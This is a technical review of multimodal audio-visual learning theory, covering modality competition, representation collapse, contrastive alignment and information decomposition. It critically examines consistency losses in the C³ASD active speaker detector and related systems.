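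The equations hold exactly only for linear networks with small initial weights. Simulated two-layer networks with a standard nonlinearity followed them closely, but only when the target was a weighted sum of the inputs. Speech transcription is not a weighted sum, and many audio-visual models start from pretrained encoders rather than small random weights. The direction of the effects may carry over to these models, but the ratios in the table can't predict how long such a model would neglect the video.

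### Modality competition

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, analysed a nonlinear network in which one modality can permanently dominate the other. The network encodes each modality with a single layer, adds the outputs and assigns the example to one of K classes. Each class has a characteristic feature in each modality. This feature is clear in most examples, but it is too weak to identify the class in a small share of them, μ₁ for one modality and μ₂ for the other.

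Let g measure how strongly the network has learned a feature. Near the start of training, g grows at a rate proportional to g raised to a power of at least 2, so a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose the power is 2 and the signals are equally strong, but the sound feature happens to start at 0.011 and the video feature at 0.010. When the sound feature reaches 1, the video feature has reached only about 0.1, so the initial 10% difference has become tenfold. The network can then classify its training examples from the sound, which leaves little error to drive learning of the video feature.

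The winner can differ from class to class. It depends on the random starting weights and on the strength of each modality's signal, and the weaker modality always has some chance of winning. The network ends up with a test error of about

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each modality wins a class. For example, suppose the sound is too weak in 2% of examples and the video in 10%, and sound wins three-quarters of the classes. The error is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%, twice that of a network trained on sound alone. A network that used both inputs fully would fail only when both were too weak, which would happen in 0.2% of examples if the weaknesses were independent.

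Huang, Lin and colleagues write that the losing encoder may do little better than random guessing, but they prove only that its error is at least 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes, that minimum is 1%, which an encoder would reach by misclassifying every example of one class. Random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time.

The theory also predicts that joint training never beats the better single modality, which is too pessimistic for many audio-visual models. Roth and colleagues' speaker detector and Tian and Xu's instrument recogniser both did better with sound and video than with video alone, so any competition between modalities in these models was incomplete. The theory better fits the same paper's experiment on product listings, in which a network trained on text and images together did worse than the best single-modality network, and the images became useless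 for some product categories.

Most of the speech recognisers that Cappellazzo and colleagues tested relied mainly on clean sound. If chance were the main cause, some similar models should rely more on sound and others more on video. Differences in the data, or in what the encoders had learned beforehand, are a more plausible explanation.

*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) extends the same theory to networks whose encoders first train separately, so that joint training does not start from random weights. In this analysis, a good starting state can prevent competition without any term that compares the modalities.

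*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) found a related effect in small transformers that had to learn from examples in their input. The first modality had more influence on this ability when the transformer trained on it before the second was added, but the second had more influence when the transformer trained on both from scratch. The layout of the input may have caused this reversal, because each label came directly after the second modality. Still, the result supports the idea that audio-visual language models favour pictures partly because many of them learned to handle pictures before sound.

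### Representation collapse

Representation collapse occurs when a model's combined features reflect only some of its modalities. In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trace it to a three-step process in the layers that combine the modalities.

1. Some neurons in these layers respond to features from more than one modality. With m modalities, the analysis puts the share of such neurons at no less than m(m − 1)d²/D², where d is the output size of the smallest encoder and D is the total output size of all of them. For two encoders with 128 outputs each, this is 2 × 128²/256², or one half.
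2. Suppose one of these neurons carries a useful sound feature and a noisy video feature. Training can't suppress the noise without also losing the useful sound. The noise offsets whatever useful information the video provides, so the model gains little from the video and comes to ignore it.
3. Gradient descent tends to change weights along only a few directions at a time. This leads it to pack features into shared neurons, even though separate neurons would let the model filter out the noise.

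The paper proposes distillation as a remedy. The encoder of the neglected modality is first trained to match the output of the encoder that the model uses. According to the paper, this frees dimensions in which the model can represent noise separately and then remove it. A stronger version, explicit basis reallocation, trains the encoders so that another network can't identify which modality a feature came from.

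The main tests used hospital records, which combine several types of patient data. For MUSE, a leading model, distillation raised the AUC for predicting death from 0.920 to 0.935, and explicit basis reallocation raised it to 0.938. Two other models also improved. Forcing models to give more weight to the neglected modality reduced the number of independent dimensions the combined features used, but both methods largely prevented this.

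These results fit the theory, but they don't show that shared neurons were the cause. Distillation also gives the neglected encoder extra training, which could help by itself. In another test in the paper, an encoder that also trained on its own classification error did better than one that learned only through the combined prediction. This simpler remedy uses no teacher and needs no agreement between modalities, but the comparison on MUSE did not include it.

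The mathematics has weaknesses too. Two of the three main theorems assume that every feature provides the same amount of information about the label, which is unrealistic for sound and lip movements. The third concerns pairs of features that cancel each other out, even though at least one is useful alone. The formal definition of such a pair requires the two features' mutual information with the label to add up to zero. But mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) can't be negative, so the sum is zero only if neither feature is useful alone, which contradicts the description.

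### The InfoNCE loss

Contrastive alignment gives training a different goal, which is to recognise which sound and picture belong together. Its most widely used loss is InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For a sound a, its matching video v⁺ and a batch of N candidate videos that includes v⁺, a common form is:

L = −log [ exp(s(a, v⁺)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(a, vⱼ)/T) ]

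Here s is the similarity between two embeddings, and the sum runs over all N videos. The temperature T controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the result. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match.

Suppose a batch contains four videos, and s/T is 2 for the correct one and 0 for the other three. The probability of the correct video is e²/(e² + 3) = 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the model gave all four videos the same score, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39.

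The mutual information between the embeddings is at least log N − L, so a lower loss raises the minimum information they share. In the example, an average loss of 0.34 would mean mutual information of at least 1.05, using natural logarithms. But this bound can't exceed log N, which is 1.39 for four videos, however much information the sound and video share.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, conclude that InfoNCE is not a valid estimate of mutual information. They fixed this with a small change to the loss, but it didn't improve performance on later tasks. Contrastive training therefore doesn't seem to need an accurate measure of information to be useful, and arguments about what information it keeps or discards are only approximate.

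### Shared and modality-specific information

InfoNCE rewards only what helps match a sound to its video. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, describe the consequences by dividing the information that two inputs provide about a label Y into three parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = S + U₁ + U₂

S is the information both inputs share, and U₁ and U₂ are the information found in only one of them. For example, evidence of a dog barking on screen is in both the sound and the picture, but evidence of a siren off screen is only in the sound.

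Suppose sound and video together provide 0.9 bits of information about the label, of which 0.5 are shared, 0.3 are only in the video and 0.1 are only in the sound. According to Liang and colleagues' main theorem, the best contrastive embeddings keep the shared 0.5 bits and lose the other 0.4. Alignment therefore loses more information about the label when more of that information is in only one modality.

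However, the theorem assumes that each embedding contains no information about the label beyond what the other modality provides, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) gives a simpler argument. Information found in only one modality doesn't affect the mutual information between the two, so contrastive training doesn't favor keeping it, though it may not favor removing it either.

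*Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2025) argues that InfoNCE pushes embeddings to keep the information shared between modalities but does not constrain the rest, so a large enough embedding can also keep information specific to one modality. The paper also argues that this leftover information explains why contrastive training often leaves the embeddings of different modalities in separate regions of the space.

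To remove it, they add a second term to the loss, which in its simplest form is the squared distance between matching embeddings:

L_total = L_InfoNCE + β × ‖z_audio − z_video‖²

The larger β is, the more strongly training discourages information that appears in only one embedding. The form of the consistency term therefore matters, because a contrastive loss can leave modality-specific information intact, while a penalty on distance directly discourages it. Almudévar and colleagues call all such information "nuisance", but it may be essential for a given task.

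Hong and colleagues' detector learns from labels as well as from consistency terms, and labels could protect useful information that alignment would otherwise discard. Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, studied this kind of combination:

L = prediction error 1 + prediction error 2 + λ × alignment error

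Each modality has its own target, and λ sets the weight of alignment. For linear encoders, if modality 2 reveals little about target 1, then encoder 1 provably can't minimise both its prediction error and the alignment error. Reducing one error increases the other, even with labels.

Thoreau and colleagues then tested nonlinear encoders on pairs of synthetic images that shared a shape but differed in whether texture or colour mattered. Predictions were worse when alignment was closer, although the difference was not significant when λ was small. In a second test, on radar and optical satellite images of forests, alignment made no difference to accuracy. They suspect that the radar images added no information that the optical images lacked, in which case alignment could lose little.

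Both tests measured accuracy on the training data, so they don't show how alignment affects new or corrupted inputs. The alignment term also trained the model to predict one embedding from the other, instead of contrasting matching and non-matching pairs. Still, this setting is closer to Hong and colleagues' than a purely contrastive setting would be, and the results suggest that a small consistency weight may be fairly safe, while a large one may lose useful information.

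### When alignment tracks performance

If alignment were generally useful, models with better-aligned embeddings would perform better. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested this with encoders trained separately on each modality. They measured alignment by checking whether pairs of examples with similar embeddings in one encoder also had similar embeddings in the other, then correlated alignment with performance across encoders of different depths.

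On synthetic data, the correlation was strong when both modalities carried the same information about the label. As more of that information became specific to one modality, the correlation fell towards zero and was sometimes negative. Real data varied as well. For alignment between the visual and audio encoders, the correlations were:

| Dataset and task | With visual performance | With audio performance |
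|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST, written and spoken digits | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| MUStARD, sarcasm | 0.404 | 0.180 |
| MOSI, sentiment | −0.135 | 0.249 |
| MOSEI, emotion | −0.193 | −0.154 |
| UR-FUNNY, humour | −0.384 | −0.369 |

In AVMNIST, a picture of a 7 and a recording of "seven" have the same label, so the outputs of good encoders naturally agree. In sarcasm and humour, by contrast, a flat voice may matter when it doesn't match the face.

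Tjandrasuwita and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such correlations to decide whether to add an alignment loss. That goes beyond the evidence, since none of these encoders was trained with one. Two good encoders may agree because both recognise the digit. Agreement would then be a result of good performance, and forcing it might not improve anything. The clips were also not corrupted, so the correlations are not direct evidence about robustness.

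Active speaker detection probably falls between these cases, because sound and picture share the timing of syllables and lip movements but each also carries information the other lacks.

### When the shared information is the wrong information

Even information that both modalities share may be useless for the task. A television studio has a recognisable set and echo, so a model could match many sounds to their videos by identifying the studio and ignoring the speech.

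Van Assel, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *When to Align, When to Predict*, worked out when this happens. They compared alignment with cross-modal prediction, which learns features by reconstructing one modality from the other. In their linear model, each modality contains a useful shared signal, its own noise, and nuisance features that may be correlated across modalities, like the set and the echo.

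Alignment picks out whatever is most strongly correlated between the modalities. The correlation of the useful signal is

ρ = κ² / √((κ² + γ_x)(κ² + γ_y))

where κ² is the power of the signal and γ_x and γ_y are the power of the noise that affects it in each modality. Alignment recovers the signal fully only if ρ is greater than the correlation of every nuisance feature, ν.

Prediction, by contrast, favours the features that most reduce reconstruction error, so it favours a nuisance feature with a large variance in the target modality even if the correlation is modest. The choice between the signal and the nuisance feature depends on how κ²/√(κ² + γ_x) for the signal compares with ν times the nuisance feature's standard deviation in the target.

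Suppose the signal has a power of 4 and the noise in each modality a power of 1. The signal then scores 4/5 = 0.8 for alignment and 4/√5 = 1.79 for prediction. Whether each method succeeds depends on the nuisance:

| Nuisance correlation | Nuisance variance in target | Alignment (signal 0.8) | Prediction (signal 1.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | nuisance 0.5, succeeds | nuisance 0.5, succeeds |
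| 0.5 | 25 | nuisance 0.5, succeeds | nuisance 2.5, fails |
| 0.9 | 1 | nuisance 0.9, fails | nuisance 0.9, succeeds |
| 0.9 | 25 | nuisance 0.9, fails | nuisance 4.5, fails |

The same formula shows how corruption in the training data could interfere with alignment. If noise raises γ_x from 1 to 12, the signal's correlation falls from 0.8 to 4/√(16 × 5) = 0.45. Alignment then favors a nuisance feature with a correlation of 0.5, which was harmless before. Joint corruption could be worse because it can create a new nuisance feature. When strong wind both adds noise to the audio and blurs the video, the two streams share information about the wind's strength, and alignment might encode that instead of the speech.

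Van Assel and colleagues confirmed the main pattern on synthetic data. Prediction failed once the nuisance correlation reached about 0.15, while alignment worked almost perfectly up to about 0.75. InfoNCE also failed only at high correlations. The non-matching examples in a batch don't prevent this failure, because the nuisance helps identify the correct match.

They also trained nonlinear networks on pairs of images from two virtual cameras, with the object's shape as the useful signal and its position as the nuisance. When the position matched perfectly across the cameras, alignment recognised shape poorly and its embeddings mainly encoded position. Prediction worked well in that case, though this did not follow from the linear theory.

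In some real data, no form of alignment or prediction helped. When measurements of starlight from the LAMOST telescope were paired with brightness records from the TESS satellite, the LAMOST data alone gave the best estimates of every property tested. For the age of stars, estimates from LAMOST alone explained 50.3% of the variance, compared with 43.1% after alignment.

None of these experiments used sound and video, and the guarantees apply only to linear encoders with unlimited data. The encoders learned without labels, whereas labels in a speaker detector would favour speech over the studio's echo. The paper offers a procedure that uses a few hundred labelled pairs to estimate whether alignment, prediction or neither is likely to work. Applying it to a speaker detector's embeddings, with and without corruption, would show whether consistency training is likely to preserve the right features.

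### The missing constraint as a cause

These theories attribute modality bias to different root causes, none of which is the lack of a consistency term. In the linear theory, the bias comes from separate encoders, small initial weights and inputs that covary unequally with the target. In modality competition, it comes from a shared error combined with a chance advantage. In representation collapse, it comes from neurons that mix useful and noisy features.

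*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) calls the bias "a structural consequence of joint training under a shared objective", and argues that the dominant modality drives the gradient when a model concatenates features late. A shared objective can't be enough to cause the bias, though, because Zhang, Latham and Saxe's early-fusion networks had one, with no consistency term, and still learned both inputs together.

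Embeddings of different modalities can align even when training includes no consistency term. Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, studied encoders that each learn from a single modality by giving similar embeddings to altered versions of the same input. When both encoders did this well, their embeddings aligned, although training never compared them.

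A consistency term could still be a remedy, and the linear example shows how. Suppose the encoders produce the embeddings w_A x_A and w_B x_B, which the model adds before a shared classifier, and training also penalises λ/2 times their average squared difference. The penalty pushes w_B in the direction

λ × (w_A S_AB − w_B S_B)

During the unimodal phase, w_B is close to zero, so the penalty pushes on w_B by about λ w_A S_AB. If the inputs are positively correlated, this speeds up the learning of B. If they are uncorrelated, this term is zero and the penalty only shrinks w_B.

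The benefit is clearest at correlation 1, where ordinary training never learns B. There S_AB is 2 and S_B is 1, so the penalty makes w_B twice w_A and the two embeddings identical. Each input then supplies half of the prediction, and the model multiplies noise in A by 1.25 instead of 2.5. Accuracy on clean data remains perfect, so the improvement appears only under corruption.

The best theoretical case for Hong and colleagues' approach is that a consistency term can make a model learn a backup that training on the labels alone does not encourage. The term helps with information that sound and video share, but may harm information that only one of them carries. But early fusion, separate pretraining, an additional loss for the neglected input or gradient rebalancing can also counter the bias.

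The theories also explain reliance on one input better than reliance on fragile cues. In the linear example, both inputs cause the target, and the closest thing to a shortcut is the temporary overshoot in A's weight. If a cue such as the opening silence in FakeAVCeleb covaries strongly with the label, the network should learn it early, but it would also do so if trained on a single input.

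## Training experiments with alignment losses

The linear example suggests that penalising disagreement could give a model a usable backup for its preferred input. Hong and colleagues tested a similar idea on a real active speaker detector. Their system, C³ASD, keeps Light-ASD's two encoders, summed embeddings and recurrent classifier, but changes the training loss. They trained it on the AVA-ActiveSpeaker films without adding corruption.

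### The three consistency losses

The first loss aligns the audio and visual embeddings of each frame, e_a and e_v:

L_inter = average over speaking frames of [1 − cos(e_a, e_v)]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. The loss is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. In plain Light-ASD the average cosine is 0.555, and adding this loss raises it to 0.834. Unlike InfoNCE, the loss doesn't push non-matching pairs apart.

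The alignment loss covers only frames in which the visible person is speaking, because otherwise the lips and the voice don't belong to the same event. If a woman is listening while her neighbour talks, aligning her closed mouth with his voice would teach the encoders a false link.

Identical embeddings for every frame would also bring this alignment loss to zero, but the classifier could not then tell speech from silence. If people speak in a quarter of the frames, the classification loss could not fall below 0.56. At the weight that Hong and colleagues use, perfect alignment would lower the total loss by less than 0.005, so minimizing the total loss does not favor identical embeddings.

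The second loss works within each modality. It separates the speaking frames of a face track (the sequence of crops showing one person) from the silent frames of the same track. For frame i, it is:

L_intra = −(1/|P|) Σⱼ log [ exp(eᵢ · eⱼ / 0.07) / Σₖ exp(eᵢ · eₖ / 0.07) ]

The first sum runs over P, the set of other frames in the track that have the same label as frame i. The second runs over all other frames in the track. All embeddings have length 1, so their dot products are cosines.

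If a speaking frame has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with another speaking frame and 0.85 with a silent one, the loss is 0.40. If the similarity with the silent frame falls to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.003. The loss is meant to create a wide gap between speaking and silent frames, so that noise has to move an embedding further before the prediction changes.

A training batch contains many people, so Hong and colleagues compare frames only within a track. Otherwise, the loss would pull one speaker's embeddings towards a mixture of everyone who is speaking.

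The third loss compares predictions:

L_pred = average over confident frames of [(p_a − p_av)² + (p_v − p_av)²]

p_a, p_v and p_av are the probabilities of speaking that the model computes from the sound, the face and both together. This is distillation inside a single model, with the combined prediction as the teacher. The loss adjusts the single-modality predictions but not the teacher. It skips frames in which the teacher gives less than 0.7 to both answers, since an unsure teacher would pass on noise. Hong and colleagues chose squared error over the more usual KL divergence because the latter can produce extremely large weight updates when the teacher's probability is close to 0 or 1.

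The complete training loss adds these terms to Light-ASD's original two:

L = L_AV + 0.5 L_V + 0.01 L_inter + 0.001 L_intra(audio) + 0.001 L_intra(video) + 0.01 L_pred

The model gains only one small layer, which produces the prediction from sound.

The audio prediction has to be the same for every face on screen, which is why Liao and colleagues had left it out. If the teacher gives 0.9 for one face and 0.1 for another, the best audio prediction is 0.5 for both, which still leaves some error. Hong and colleagues restrict their alignment loss to speaking frames but apply the loss on the audio prediction to confident silent frames too.

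### Gains under corruption

Hong and colleagues corrupted the video in the AVA-ActiveSpeaker validation clips by covering faces with pasted objects and adding visual noise, or by pixelating the faces. They corrupted the sound with recordings of real places from the DEMAND collection, and with babble, music and other noises from the MUSAN collection. The table shows mAP for Light-ASD and C³ASD. The last column gives the share of Light-ASD's drop in mAP that the new training recovered.

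| Condition | Light-ASD | C³ASD | Share of loss repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.6 | 93.8 | |
| DEMAND noise | 90.2 | 90.7 | 9% |
| Pixelated faces | 93.15 | 93.47 | 28% |
| Covered faces | 76.86 | 78.90 | 11% |
| Pixelated faces and DEMAND noise | 89.5 | 90.2 | 12% |
| Covered faces and DEMAND noise | 71.5 | 72.5 | 4% |

Covering the faces lowers Light-ASD's score by 16.75 points and C³ASD's by 14.90, so the new losses recover about a ninth of the drop. They recover 28% of the drop from pixelation, but that drop is less than half a point for Light-ASD. Sound alone could never fully make up for covered faces.

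Covering the faces and adding noise together causes the largest loss, and C³ASD recovers only about a twenty-seventh of it. The gain is similar with MUSAN noise instead, at 1.23 points. Most of the damage from joint corruption remains, although Hong and colleagues present such corruption as the main problem their method addresses.

Covering faces and adding DEMAND noise together lowers Light-ASD's score by 1.9 points more than the sum of the two separate drops. For C³ASD, the excess is 3.3 points. As with CAV-MAE, a larger excess suggests that a clean stream makes up for a damaged one more often, which fits the proposal that one stream can act as a backup for the other.

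The gains also vary across DEMAND recordings, from 0.1 to 2.1 points with covered faces. The café and cafeteria scores are identical for every detector, so probably only seven of the eight recordings are distinct.

Hong and colleagues also added their losses to two larger detectors, TalkNet and ADENet. TalkNet gained far more than Light-ASD, rising from 62.6 to 68.1 with covered faces and DEMAND noise. This is their best evidence that the losses can help under joint corruption. ADENet rose from 61.1 to 61.9 in the same comparison, but they report 62.2 for unmodified ADENet in their main results. Against that baseline, adding the losses would lower the score by 0.3 points.

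### Recordings from outside the films

A more robust detector should do better on unfamiliar recordings as well as on synthetic corruption. Hong and colleagues tested this on *WASD*, a dataset that Roxo, Costa and colleagues (2023) designed to be harder than film footage. It contains 30 hours from 164 YouTube videos, in five groups: good conditions, impaired speech, covered faces, other people's voices and surveillance footage.

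C³ASD scored 86.1 on WASD after training only on the films, and Light-ASD scored 85.3. But *GateFusion* (Wang, Ha and colleagues, 2025) and *ROAM-ASD* (Wang and Van hamme, 2026) both report 86.2 for Light-ASD in the same test, and by that figure C³ASD has no advantage. The discrepancy is larger for TalkNet, which scored 78.4 in Hong and colleagues' test and 85.0 in the other two papers.

On clean films, too, Liao and colleagues reported 94.1 for Light-ASD, while Hong and colleagues got 93.6 when they trained it themselves. Comparing C³ASD with their own copy is reasonable because both went through the same procedure. Still, the 0.5-point gap between the two Light-ASD scores is larger than the gain from the consistency losses on clean data. LR-ASD, a smaller successor, scores 94.5 on clean films, but Hong and colleagues left it out of their corruption tests because its design is so similar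 to Light-ASD's.

WASD also shows which conditions are hard in practice. Light-ASD trained on WASD scores 97.8 in good conditions, 95.4 with covered faces, 84.7 with other voices and 77.9 on surveillance footage. Covered faces lower the score by only 2.4 points, far less than the objects that Hong and colleagues pasted onto film clips did. The pasted objects may be more severe, but the WASD detector was also trained on covered faces. According to *FabuLight-ASD* (2024), the same clip can appear in both the training and validation parts of WASD, which may inflate the scores of detectors trained on it.

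Newer detectors have improved much more on these recordings. After training only on the films, GateFusion scored 88.8 on WASD and ROAM-ASD scored 92.7. ROAM-ASD has no alignment loss, but it uses speech and lip-reading encoders trained on large outside collections, so its higher score doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary.

### Which loss does the work

Hong and colleagues trained versions of the detector with different combinations of losses. They tested some on clean films and all of them under joint corruption:

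| Losses added to Light-ASD | Clean | Joint corruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.61 | 82.27 |
| Alignment | 93.70 | 89.67 |
| Clustering | 93.62 | 89.85 |
| Prediction matching | 93.68 | 89.96 |
| Alignment and clustering | not given | 89.48 |
| Alignment and prediction matching | not given | 90.09 |
| Clustering and prediction matching | not given | 89.96 |
| All three | 93.80 | 90.19 |

The clean results can't show which loss brings robustness. In the joint results, the first score, 82.27 for Light-ASD, is probably wrong, and it makes any one of the losses appear to add more than seven points. The complete system's scores in these results match its scores with pixelated faces and DEMAND noise, and the main results give Light-ASD 89.5 for that condition.

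If 89.5 is correct, alignment alone adds about 0.2 points, prediction matching alone adds about 0.5, and alignment and clustering together add nothing. Prediction matching, the distillation term, would then be the most useful of the three, although Hong and colleagues' explanation focuses on how the embeddings relate to each other. Even this reading is uncertain, because the scores for prediction matching with and without clustering are identical for all eight noise recordings, which suggests a copying error.

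The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. Training the same network twice from different random weights usually gives slightly different scores, and Hong and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a measure of spread. A gain of 2.04 points with covered faces is less likely to be luck than a gain of 0.2 on clean films, but nobody can estimate how much less likely without knowing the spread.

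Hong and colleagues' test of different loss weights adds to the doubt. On clean films, their chosen weights scored 93.83, while the other five settings scored between 93.34 and 93.51, all below Light-ASD's 93.61. They say the method is "not highly sensitive" to these choices, but setting all four weights to 0.001, or all four to 0.01, was enough to bring the score below Light-ASD's.

They also chose the weights by validation performance and then reported results on the AVA-ActiveSpeaker validation set. Picking the best of six settings tends to favour one that scored well by chance. Other detectors are also evaluated on these clips because the labels for the official test set aren't public, so testing on new data would help.

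For comparison, Liao and colleagues raised Light-ASD's score on clean data from 93.1 to 94.1 with two changes, neither of which compares the two modalities. They added the prediction from the face and a setting that gradually sharpens the predicted probabilities during training.

### Anchoring a sum of embeddings

Hong and colleagues argue that alignment lets a clean visual embedding anchor the sum when noise disturbs the audio embedding. A simple example, not from their paper, shows when this works. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and a positive first number in the sum means "speaking". On a clean speaking frame, both embeddings are (1, 0), so the sum is (2, 0).

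Suppose the audio and video embeddings are perfectly aligned on clean input. If noise moves the audio embedding to (−0.5, 0), the sum becomes (0.5, 0) and the answer is still correct. If noise moves it to (−3, 0), the sum becomes (−2, 0) and the detector marks the speaker as silent.

Hong and colleagues offer a general limit. If noise adds a vector δ to the audio embedding, they state that the sum turns by an angle of at most:

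arctan( |δ| / |e_a + e_v| )

The arctan formula is wrong because its result can never exceed 90 degrees. In the second case, δ is (−4, 0) and the formula gives a maximum of 63 degrees, but the sum turns by 180 degrees. The correct formula uses arcsin instead of arctan and applies only when δ is shorter than the clean sum. A longer δ can turn the sum in any direction.

Alignment helps against moderate noise because the sum of two embeddings is longer when they point in more similar directions. For embeddings of length 1, raising the cosine from 0.555 to 0.834 lengthens the sum from 1.76 to 1.92, so a δ of length 1 could turn the sum by at most 31 degrees instead of 35. An improvement of this size is more consistent with the modest gains than with the idea of a firm anchor.

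The alignment loss also does not depend on the lengths of the embeddings. It is zero for a visual embedding of (1, 0) and an audio embedding of (10, 0), although their sum would depend almost entirely on the sound. If noise reversed the audio embedding, the sum would be (−9, 0). Since training includes no corrupted examples, none of the three losses directly limits how far noise can move an embedding. A weight on the audio embedding that shrank when the sound became unreliable would address this more directly than alignment does.

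### Evidence for learned shortcuts

Better scores support the claim that detectors learn fragile shortcuts only if the improvement can be linked to a shortcut. Hong and colleagues' main evidence for such a link is a plot in which audio and visual embeddings occupy separate regions in Light-ASD but overlap in C³ASD. The average distance between matching embeddings is 0.67 in Light-ASD and 0.13 in C³ASD. However, in a similar plot in their appendix, Light-ASD's distance is 0.276, so the size of the change is unclear.

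Audio and visual embeddings that occupy separate regions don't prove that a model uses a shortcut. For example, if audio embeddings are (5, 1) for speech and (5, −1) for silence, and visual embeddings are (−5, 1) for speech and (−5, −1) for silence, the two groups are far apart, but the second number marks speech in the same way in both. The sums are (0, 2) for speech and (0, −2) for silence. Moving the groups together by changing the first number would make the plot look better without changing any prediction.

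Light-ASD's extra loss for the face also makes the model less likely to ignore the video. Covering faces hurts the detector's performance far more than noise does, so it relies on the face. This reliance is a modality bias, but the task justifies it.

Hong and colleagues added noise to the sound and measured the average gap between the combined prediction and the prediction from the face. Prediction matching reduced this gap from 0.216 to 0.056 at −5 dB and from 0.324 to 0.162 at −10 dB. They conclude that the model suppresses unreliable sound.

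This is plausible because the picture was clean, but two predictions can agree and both be wrong. A model that ignored sound would have no gap, and it would do badly whenever a person chewed or yawned. The accuracy gains under noise are also much smaller than the change in agreement. On the DEMAND recordings, C³ASD gains half a point.

Prediction matching could even spread a shortcut. In the earlier example, a studio switches on each actor's microphone only for that actor's lines, so a detector can rely on the microphone's hiss. That detector will be confident and correct on the studio's films, and those frames will pass the 0.7 threshold, which measures the teacher's confidence but not which cue produced it. Training will then push the prediction from the sound to match a teacher that depends on the hiss.

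Hong and colleagues also did not test a Light-ASD trained on noisy or partly covered clips without consistency losses, which is the comparison that could identify the cause of the improvement. Their results are therefore evidence only that such losses can improve robustness a little.

### Alignment in other speaker detectors

GateFusion, a second test of alignment losses, runs two large pretrained encoders and feeds features from several layers of each into the other, with learned gates controlling how much passes. Wang and colleagues added a loss that pulls the predictions from sound alone and from the face alone towards the combined prediction. This loss resembles Hong and colleagues' third loss, but it uses KL divergence and covers only frames where the person on screen is speaking, because other frames may contain the voices of people off screen.

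On Ego4D-ASD, 50 hours of video from wearable cameras, adding the alignment loss to the gated model raised mAP from 76.33 to 76.57. Adding a second loss, which penalises the face branch for predicting speech in silent frames, raised it to 77.80. The second loss compares one modality with the labels and does not enforce agreement between modalities, yet its gain was about five times as large.

Wang and colleagues tested corruption only with both losses together:

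| Condition | Without the losses | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.33 | 77.80 |
| White noise in the sound | 60.10 | 64.06 |
| Blurred video | 70.80 | 71.73 |

Under noise, the alignment losses reduced the drop in score by about 15%. Under blur, they raised the score by less than they did on clean video, so the drop caused by blur grew from 5.5 to 6.1 points. When one modality was missing completely, the model trained with the losses did slightly worse than the one trained without them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tighter coupling between the modalities, which makes a missing input unlike anything in the model's training. This casts some doubt on Hong and colleagues' argument that alignment gives the model something to fall back on.

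The results for TalkNCE support alignment more strongly. TalkNCE adds contrastive alignment to LoCoNet, a detector that processes several faces at once. On UniTalk, Nguyen and colleagues' collection of real-world video, it scored 83.2 overall against LoCoNet's 82.2. Most of the gain came in noisy scenes, where the score rose from 80.0 to 84.1. After training on UniTalk, TalkNCE also did better on the AVA films, with 88.0 against 84.4. These are natural recordings, so the gain doesn't depend on artificial noise.

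However, the same loss can't make up for unsuitable training data. Wang and Van hamme report that TalkNCE, when trained on Active Speakers in the Wild (Kim, Heo and colleagues, *Look Who's Talking*, 2021), scored 96.1 on that collection but only 29.2 on the AVA films, little better than random ranking. ROAM-ASD, trained on the same collection, scored 88.5 on the films. Its better encoders may explain much of the difference, but the alignment loss didn't stop TalkNCE from learning patterns that worked only on its training collection.

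### Sounds that don't match the picture

Sound and picture often describe different things, as with an off-screen siren, and aligning such pairs can teach a model false links.

C³ASD avoids most of this problem by using speaking labels to remove frames in which the voice belongs to somebody else. Some mismatches remain, as in dubbed films, where the actor's lips and the voice belong to different performances. If a speaker covers her mouth, the frame is still labelled as speaking, and the alignment loss pulls an embedding of her hand towards her voice. Models that learn from unlabelled video have no speaking labels to use for removing mismatched frames.

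One remedy is to align each pair only as strongly as its contents match. Emara, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Pairs Align*, used separate captions for the picture and the sound. A language model compared the captions and scored their agreement from 0 to 1. The score then became the pair's weight in the contrastive loss:

L = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In one example, the picture shows a man swinging a golf club, the sound is a man's voice, and the agreement score is 0.23. In a batch of two pairs, this clip and a perfectly matched one, the golf clip would contribute 19% of the total weight instead of half. All pairs count equally at the start of training, and the lower weights are phased in gradually. The captions aren't needed after training.

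The scores had a correlation of 0.957 with people's ratings of 200 clips. Emara and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 clips and tested whether it could find the right video for a sound and the right sound for a video. Weighting raised the sum of six success rates from 211.5 to 224.1, out of a maximum of 600.

Discarding poorly matched pairs worked much worse. Removing those with scores below 0.4 lowered the total to 160.4, and removing those below 0.7 lowered it to 69.2. Partly matched pairs evidently still help the model learn, though discarding them also leaves less training data. As expected, the weighted model did slightly worse than the ordinary one on test pairs with scores below 0.2, because such pairs counted for less in its training.

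Emara and colleagues then shuffled the soundtracks of 15% of the training clips. The ordinary model's total fell by 30.8 points and the weighted model's by 28.9. Weighting improved retrieval with or without shuffling, but it prevented little of the damage from the wrong soundtracks. The test clips were clean, so the experiment does not show whether weighting helps with noise or covered objects.

Hong and colleagues' loss gives speaking frames a weight of 1 and silent frames a weight of 0. A graded version could give less weight to dubbed clips or covered mouths. Nobody has yet tried this on C³ASD.

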